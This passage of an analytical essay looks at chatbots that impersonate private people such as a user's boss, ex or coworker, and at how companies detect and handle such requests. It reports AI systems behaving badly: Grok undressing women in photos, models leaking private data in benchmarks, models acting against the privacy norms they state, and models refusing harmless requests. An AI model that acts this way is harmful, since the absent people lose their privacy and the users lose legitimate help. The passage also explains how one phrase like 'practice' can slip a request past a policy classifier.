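OpenAI has a separate process for people to ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers, even if they have no account. This could help someone if the model produces a false biography of them. It does not work well for the four requests, because the user supplies the information about the boss or the ex in the same conversation and can type or upload it again.

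A person who finds a public bot can at least report it to the platform by name, as Drew Crecente did before his brother's public complaint got an answer. If the bot includes intimate images, the legal removal duties described earlier may also apply. On Meta's social platforms, some protections for private adults apply only if the person concerned reports the material themselves, so a friend who finds it first may have to tell them.

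Private role-play is much harder to complain about. Suppose a woman suspects that her former partner has uploaded their messages. She has no link or transcript, and probably doesn't know which company's model he used. To investigate, the company would have to identify his account and read his conversations based only on her suspicion. If it then told her what it found, it would disclose his private chats.

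That procedure would be dangerous, because an abuser could use it to find out what a former partner had told a chatbot about him. A company could reduce the danger by investigating without reporting back and acting only if it found a serious breach, but then the person who complained would never learn whether she had been right. A complaint process can therefore deal reasonably well with replicas that have become public, but it can't do much about private ones, where nearly all the protection has to come from what the model does at the time.

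### What is known about enforcement

In an undated post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports testing how closely its models follow the Spec. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Among earlier models, those that reason before answering complied distinctly more often than those that do not. The prompts covered every part of the Spec that concerns text-only interactions, but not images or agents that take actions. The results are evidence that the rules have some effect on the models and that a substantial minority of answers still depart from them. The overall scores do not show how well the models follow the rules when asked to play an ex, and compliance there could be much better or worse than average.

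OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Cornelißen observes that only use can show how well the models follow the spec. OpenAI made the same statement about the 2025 edition.

The best-known failures at other companies mostly involve images or celebrities. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift and other stars on Meta's platforms, made without permission. Meta's rules for user-made characters prohibited direct impersonation. The company said parodies were acceptable if labeled, but some of the bots had no label. A Meta employee had made at least three of the bots. Since Meta missed bots of such famous people, it is unlikely to have noticed bots of private individuals.

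In January 2026, users of X were getting Grok to undress women in ordinary photos, despite xAI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people. Some of the pictures showed women in bikinis, so it was arguable whether the ban applied. X restricted the feature only after regulators in several countries responded. The women could find out because the pictures were public, often posted in replies to them, but a coworker depicted in a private written role-play would have no such warning.

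Failures leave public evidence, but refusals in private conversations usually don't, so press reports can't show how often models refuse to role-play a sexual scene about a private individual or imitate a user's ex. A company could publish that figure without identifying anyone, along with how many complaints it receives from non-users and how many of those complaints lead to action.

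## How a model could recognise these requests and respond

A model deciding whether to play a private person usually has only the user's messages, any attached files and perhaps some notes from earlier conversations.

### Signals in the conversation

The most common signal is a relationship word with a name, such as "my boss Karen" or "my ex Tom". It suggests that the person is real and private, although a novelist may also write in the first person about a fictional boss. It doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because a request for a salary talk and a request for a sexual scene can both start this way.

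Uploaded messages reveal more about the source material, but people share other people's words with chatbots for many reasons. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that users often disclose information about others in ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. An employee who pastes in a tense email from the boss and asks for help replying is not building a replica. An upload is much stronger evidence of a replica when it covers years of messages and the user asks the model to answer in the sender's voice.

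Sometimes the model never sees the messages. For example, the program that Zhou and colleagues built reduces them to a written description under an alias. A model that loads only this description sees text much like a novelist's notes on a character. The program records where the material came from in a separate file, which the model would also have to read to find out.

Contact details are easier to interpret, because a rehearsal hardly ever needs a home address or phone number. Existing assistants seem to detect such details more readily than other personal information. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of how commercial assistants handle personal information they remember, found that the assistants refused most often when the information was an identifier (31.3%) and rarely when it was a preference (4.8%). A model may therefore refuse to include a neighbour's phone number in a public bot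 but include the fears an ex confided.

A photo is weaker evidence that someone is real, because it could show a stranger or an AI-generated face. But a typed rehearsal doesn't need a photo, so including one suggests the user wants pictures or a public profile.

Sexual content is easy to spot. It greatly increases the potential harm if the coworker being role-played is a real person, but the model needs other signals to judge whether she is.

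Hostility is much harder to interpret. An employee who is furious with the boss may be the one who most needs to practise, and a survivor who confronts a simulated abuser will probably be angry. The words the user wants the simulated person to say are often more informative than the anger. A user who wants to tell the boss "you humiliated me" is confronting him, but one who asks the simulated boss to confess to fraud in short, quotable sentences may be planning to pass the confession off as real.

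Signs of fixation include returning to a simulated ex every night, treating its replies as information about the real person, and asking where the ex will be on Thursday evening. The question about Thursday is alarming even in a single message. The other signs usually emerge over weeks, so a model can detect them only if it has a record of earlier conversations, and that record would hold still more information about the ex.

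Plans to publish or send the output matter because they involve other people. A request to "make it sound as if he really wrote it" turns a role-play into preparation for impersonation. Models that can send messages themselves need particular care. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to pass on a third party's private information and found that models refused less often when they acted through a communication tool, although the size of the drop varied.

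### What the model cannot know

A model cannot check whether the absent party has consented. The user can type "she said it's fine", but *MemArena* (2026), a test of assistants that hold personal memories, would class that as an unverified assertion. *MemArena* tried to measure how far false claims of permission would sway two small models, but the models were already disclosing 94% to 99% of the facts they should have withheld, so the claims could hardly increase disclosure.

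Reliable consent has to come from outside the conversation. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which describes a system for imitating social media influencers, recommends limiting it to influencers who have explicitly authorised it, having people review posts before publication, and letting influencers withdraw. A platform that hosts public bots could adopt similar rules. A chatbot could not easily get consent from a user's ex, because a message asking for it might itself be unwelcome contact.

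The model can't tell whether a name belongs to a real person the user knows. A web search for "Tom Becker" might find dozens of people or nobody relevant, and neither result would show whether the user once had a roommate by that name. The search could also bring more of a stranger's personal information into the conversation.

These requests are harder to recognise when the user changes the person's name. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the character's name from the description a model was given to role-play but left the rest unchanged. Harry Potter's profile still listed Ron and Hermione as his friends, so most readers could identify him. A coworker's colleagues could identify her just as easily from her job, her dog and the way she laughs. But the model has no prior information about her, so it can't identify her unless the user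 named her earlier in the conversation.

If the user did name the real person, the model should treat a renamed character as still being her until the identifying details change too. Muse's "fictional" double of Vanniall failed this test because it kept identifying details.

Finally, the model often has no information about who will read its output. OpenAI's 2025 rules note that a model running inside another company's app cannot determine whether there is a separate user, or what that user sees. Text that looks like a private rehearsal could be appearing on a public page.

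### Tests of privacy judgment

Most recent privacy benchmarks are based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. One of them, *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 97 short stories in which someone was about to share data that described several people, such as a group photo or a shared chat. Six of the models recognised in more than 90% of cases that the data belonged to more than one person, but seven of the eight scored below 74% at naming the other people affected.

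The two largest Qwen models in the test correctly judged the sharing inappropriate 91% to 96% of the time. But the sharing was inappropriate in every story, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%, and the test can't show whether a model would sensibly allow the salary talk. All eight models tested were open models from 2024, well behind today's best.

Leading models also leaked private information in over 25% of interactions in PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark that Hussain and colleagues cite. They cite a second benchmark, CIMemories (2025), which gives an assistant a store of facts about a user. Models frequently revealed sensitive facts in tasks where those facts didn't belong. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that small variations can change a model's judgment, and that larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem in tests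 with company documents.

*It Takes Two* (2026) introduced a training method that cut a small model's privacy violations on the CIMemories benchmark from about 26% to under 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that seemingly harmless fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can weaken its ability to judge what is private. A company that fine-tunes a model to be a warmer companion should therefore retest the model's privacy judgment.

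A model can also give the right answer and not act on it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) notes that PrivacyLens exposed a gap between the privacy norms models could state and what they did when carrying out instructions. A model might respond that an ex would hate being imitated, then imitate her in its next message. A useful test therefore has to include role-play as well as questions about it.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

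In addition to relying on the main model's judgment, a company can run a classifier, usually a smaller model, that checks each conversation against the company's rules. Older classifiers learned a fixed list of harms in training. Newer ones take the rules as input along with the conversation, so a company could add a rule about private individuals without retraining.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies to 1,000 invented conversations. The policies covered ten areas, including privacy, defamation and sexual content. At the easiest level, a policy had about 16 separate rules, and the conversation broke five or six of them. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated the rules using the terms of an unfamiliar, fictional framework.

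| Exact set of broken rules identified | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In an unfamiliar framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a dedicated classifier | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The models would score higher on a single yes-or-no question. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 52% of the time. Newer models may also do better. The drop from the first column to the second is more worrying, because any sensible rule about private individuals would need exceptions, such as "do not imitate someone from their private messages, except for a short rehearsal".

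At the easiest level, models often made the mistake of matching a keyword without checking who had said it or whether they had denied it. A user who writes "nothing sexual, I just want to practise asking my coworker Dana out for coffee" could trigger that mistake. When applying exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to fit and ignored the rest of the conversation. Someone who uploads ten years of messages and mentions "practice" once might be given the rehearsal exception.

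Asking the dedicated classifier about one rule at a time raised its score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. A company might therefore do better to ask a small classifier several short questions, such as whether the person seems real and whether anyone else will see the output, than to give it a long policy.

Speed also matters because the user is waiting. *LPG* (2026) reports that classifiers take more than ten times as long when they write out their reasoning. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster system that finds the relevant part of a policy and then applies it, taking about a quarter of a second in total. It judged safety correctly in 93.72% of 7,033 cases. This result is not comparable with that of Zhang and colleagues because the tasks were different, and neither result measures how well a classifier would recognise a replica of somebody's ex.

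### Needless refusals

A model can refuse many harmless requests and still protect absent people badly. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (*r* = -0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one benchmark but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while another kept both rates below 1%.

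*Blind Refusal* (2026) attributes some needless refusals to training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests but also makes them refuse harmless ones that look similar. But one model did well at both staying safe and avoiding needless refusals, which shows that safety doesn't always require frequent refusals.

Older tests of needless refusal no longer separate current models well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic sets left little room for improvement. Models have evidently learned that "killing" a computer program is fine, but this tells us little about whether they would needlessly refuse to play somebody's boss.

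People don't agree on which refusals are needless for private role-play. If a model declines to play an ex from old messages, someone who would allow role-play unless harm is shown will call the refusal a mistake, while someone who requires consent will call it correct. A benchmark would have to report a separate score for each ethical position.

### No benchmark for imitating private people

No published benchmark appears to test whether a model should play a particular private individual. Shi and colleagues measured how convincingly models can imitate one, not whether they should. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept identifiable real people out of their conversations.

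*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) has the closest match, a category called "Privacy & Impersonation". One of its prompts asks for a snippet of lyrics from Adele's next album. One answer passed because it added that the lyrics were not really hers, while another failed because it invented a leak from a listening session. This is a reasonable test of honesty, but Adele is a very public figure, and a disclaimer that the content is invented does not settle whether a model should play a coworker in a sexual scene.

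A better benchmark would change one feature of a request at a time. The same boss could appear in a rehearsal, in a fake confession meant for colleagues and in a sexual scene. Other versions could replace a description with an archive of messages, or rename the person halfway through. The benchmark would need many harmless requests, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

### Why a good filter makes so many mistakes

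Most requests to play a private person are probably harmless, so even an accurate filter can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 450 harmful requests and 475 harmless ones.

| Invented example | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
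|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The filter's flags are right 49% of the time. If only 100 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, it would flag 90 of them and 495 harmless requests, so 15% of its flags would be right.

The filter can still be useful. If the model declines every flagged request, it prevents 450 harmful role-plays but also blocks 475 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a typical harmful role-play does more damage than refusing a harmless one. That seems true of a bot that gives out a neighbour's address, but much less obviously true of a slightly unkind imitation of the user's boss that only the user will see.

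The filter's flags are also more often right in groups of requests where harm is more common. If half the requests in a group are harmful, about 95% of the flags will be right. Erotic role-play with a named coworker may be such a group, but role-play with a named boss almost certainly isn't. A company should therefore combine signals before acting, and not treat a relationship word with a name as suspicious by itself.

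The figure of 500 also depends on an ethical judgment. Someone who thinks that all role-play requires consent would count nearly all 10,000 requests as wrong, and would consider a filter that stopped 925 far too lenient.

### The possible responses

A model has more options than playing the part or refusing, and a flag need not lead to a refusal.

| Response | Cost to the user | Cost to the absent party |
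|---|---|---|
| Play the part | May mistake invented replies for the person's real views | The model invents words in their voice, perhaps using their private messages |
| Play a generic character | Less realism | Very little, unless added details recreate the person |
| Describe in the third person how they might react | No practice at answering them | Speculation about them, though not in their voice |
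| Coach the user | Nobody to practise against | Very little |
| Ask about purpose | A delay, and perhaps a painful explanation | None from the question, but a lie may unlock the role-play |
| Leave the role partway | An interruption, perhaps at a bad moment | Whatever the model has already written remains |
| Decline | No help, or a move to a less careful product | None from this model |

*Playing a generic character* is often a good compromise. For the salary talk, the model could play a blunt manager who likes figures, without using the boss's name. The Rehearsal experiment suggests that the user probably loses little. The compromise fails when the user wants the particular person, as in the case of the ex, or keeps adding details until the character is the coworker again.

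*A third-person description* of how an ex might react makes it clear that the model is guessing. A user can tell that "From what you've told me, she might be angry at first" is a guess, but could easily mistake "I'm still angry with you", written in the ex's own style, for how she really feels. The model can still speculate too freely, especially if it has read years of messages. But if the user supplies only their own account, this response is hard to condemn, because a friend would also guess how an ex might react.

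*Coaching* focuses on the user rather than the absent person. The model can help an employee decide what salary to ask for and how to answer if the budget is frozen. It can also ask someone who misses an ex what they hope to hear, then help them think about why. Coaching can't give the user practice at being contradicted, which may be what a nervous employee needs.

*Asking about purpose* makes sense only if the answer would change what the model does. The purpose of the salary talk is already clear, so asking would only annoy the user. For the rebuilt ex, the model could ask whether the user has a real conversation coming up. Since users can lie, the model should respond to a "yes" with only something modest, such as a ten-minute rehearsal based on the user's description. The model should also accept a short answer, so that a survivor doesn't have to recount an assault to get help.

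*Leaving the role* is useful when a conversation changes. If the rehearsal with the boss turns sexual, or the user asks a simulated ex "do you regret leaving me?", the model can step out and explain that it doesn't know what the real person feels. It may then be able to resume. *RealityTest* (2026) says that people who begin an immersive conversation knowing it involves an AI may become disoriented over time, which is another reason for such reminders.

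Some role-play tests discourage models from leaving the role. In *Deep Persona* (2026), an evaluator mentions a shared memory that never happened. The model passes if it denies the memory in character and fails if it leaves the role to say that it is an AI. That standard is fine for an invented character, but when the model is playing a user's ex, the denial is one more statement in the ex's voice. *RMTBench* (2025) scores safety separately from staying in character, which is better, though a model that sensibly leaves the role still loses marks for doing so. Companies that train models to do well on such tests may make them worse at stopping when they should.

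*Declining* gives the absent person the clearest protection, but how a model declines matters because many flagged users will have done nothing wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o, an older model, and found that 72% used the same words to apologise and say it could not assist. Newer models give more varied answers with reasons. Explaining that the model won't write a sexual scene about a real coworker, and offering an invented character instead, is more respectful than implying that the user is a stalker.

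Users' reactions are an incomplete guide to which response is best, because they measure how the user feels and leave out the views of the person being role-played. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine having a harmless or malicious motive and rate a chatbot's answers. People liked full compliance best, even when their imagined motive was malicious. Among the alternatives, they preferred general information without usable detail, which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

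The preferred alternative in that study was also deliberately vague, and it did not disclose that anything was being held back. Copying this would be a mistake when a model role-plays a private individual. If the model quietly replaced the ex with a blander character, the user might mistake the blandness for the ex's indifference, so the model should tell the user about the substitution.

### The four requests under the three ethical positions

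The three positions often recommend different responses, but each request has at least one response that all three accept.

| Request | Allow unless harm is shown | Require consent | Judge by purpose and source material | Acceptable to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary talk | Play the boss | Play an invented boss, or coach | Play the boss from the description | An invented boss, or coaching |
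| Rebuilt ex | Play the ex, but leave the role at signs of fixation | Decline the part and talk about the break-up | Decline to use the archive, perhaps offer a short rehearsal from a description | A conversation about the break-up |
| Sexual scene | Play the coworker while it stays private | Decline, offer an invented adult | Decline, offer an invented adult | An invented adult who is not based on her |
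| Public bot | Build it if it has a clear label and endangers nobody | Decline, offer an invented neighbour | Decline, offer an invented neighbour | An invented neighbour |

The disagreement matters little for the salary talk, since an invented boss would serve the employee nearly as well as the real one. That doesn't justify insisting on the invented boss, because two of the three positions allow the model to play the real one from a short description, and refusing would protect him from almost nothing. A reasonable default is to play the real boss, have the character push back realistically, and stop if the user starts collecting quotations to show colleagues.

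The disagreement is much harder to avoid when a user asks a model to play an ex based on their private messages. All three positions accept a model that only talks about the break-up, but that isn't what the user asked for, and under the permissive position the user is entitled to choose the role-play. Under the other two, using the messages this way wrongs the person who wrote them. A company has to choose, and using the messages is hard to justify when the evidence that such replicas help is weak. The short rehearsal is easier to defend because it needs little private information and has a natural end.

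Only the permissive position supports playing the coworker in the sexual scene, and only if the scene stays private, which the model cannot guarantee. Playing an invented adult is therefore the better default. On products whose rules forbid erotica, the model would have to decline the invented character too. A claim that the coworker has agreed shouldn't change the answer, because anyone can make that claim and the model can't check it.

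Under all three positions, a public bot of the neighbour is unacceptable if it gives out her address, passes itself off as her or invites strangers to visit. The positions differ only on whether a harmless, clearly labelled bot is acceptable. With a public bot, unlike in the private cases, a company can check for consent outside the conversation. It could hold back any bot that appears to depict a private individual until that person confirms that they agree, and the maker could publish a bot of an invented neighbour in the meantime.
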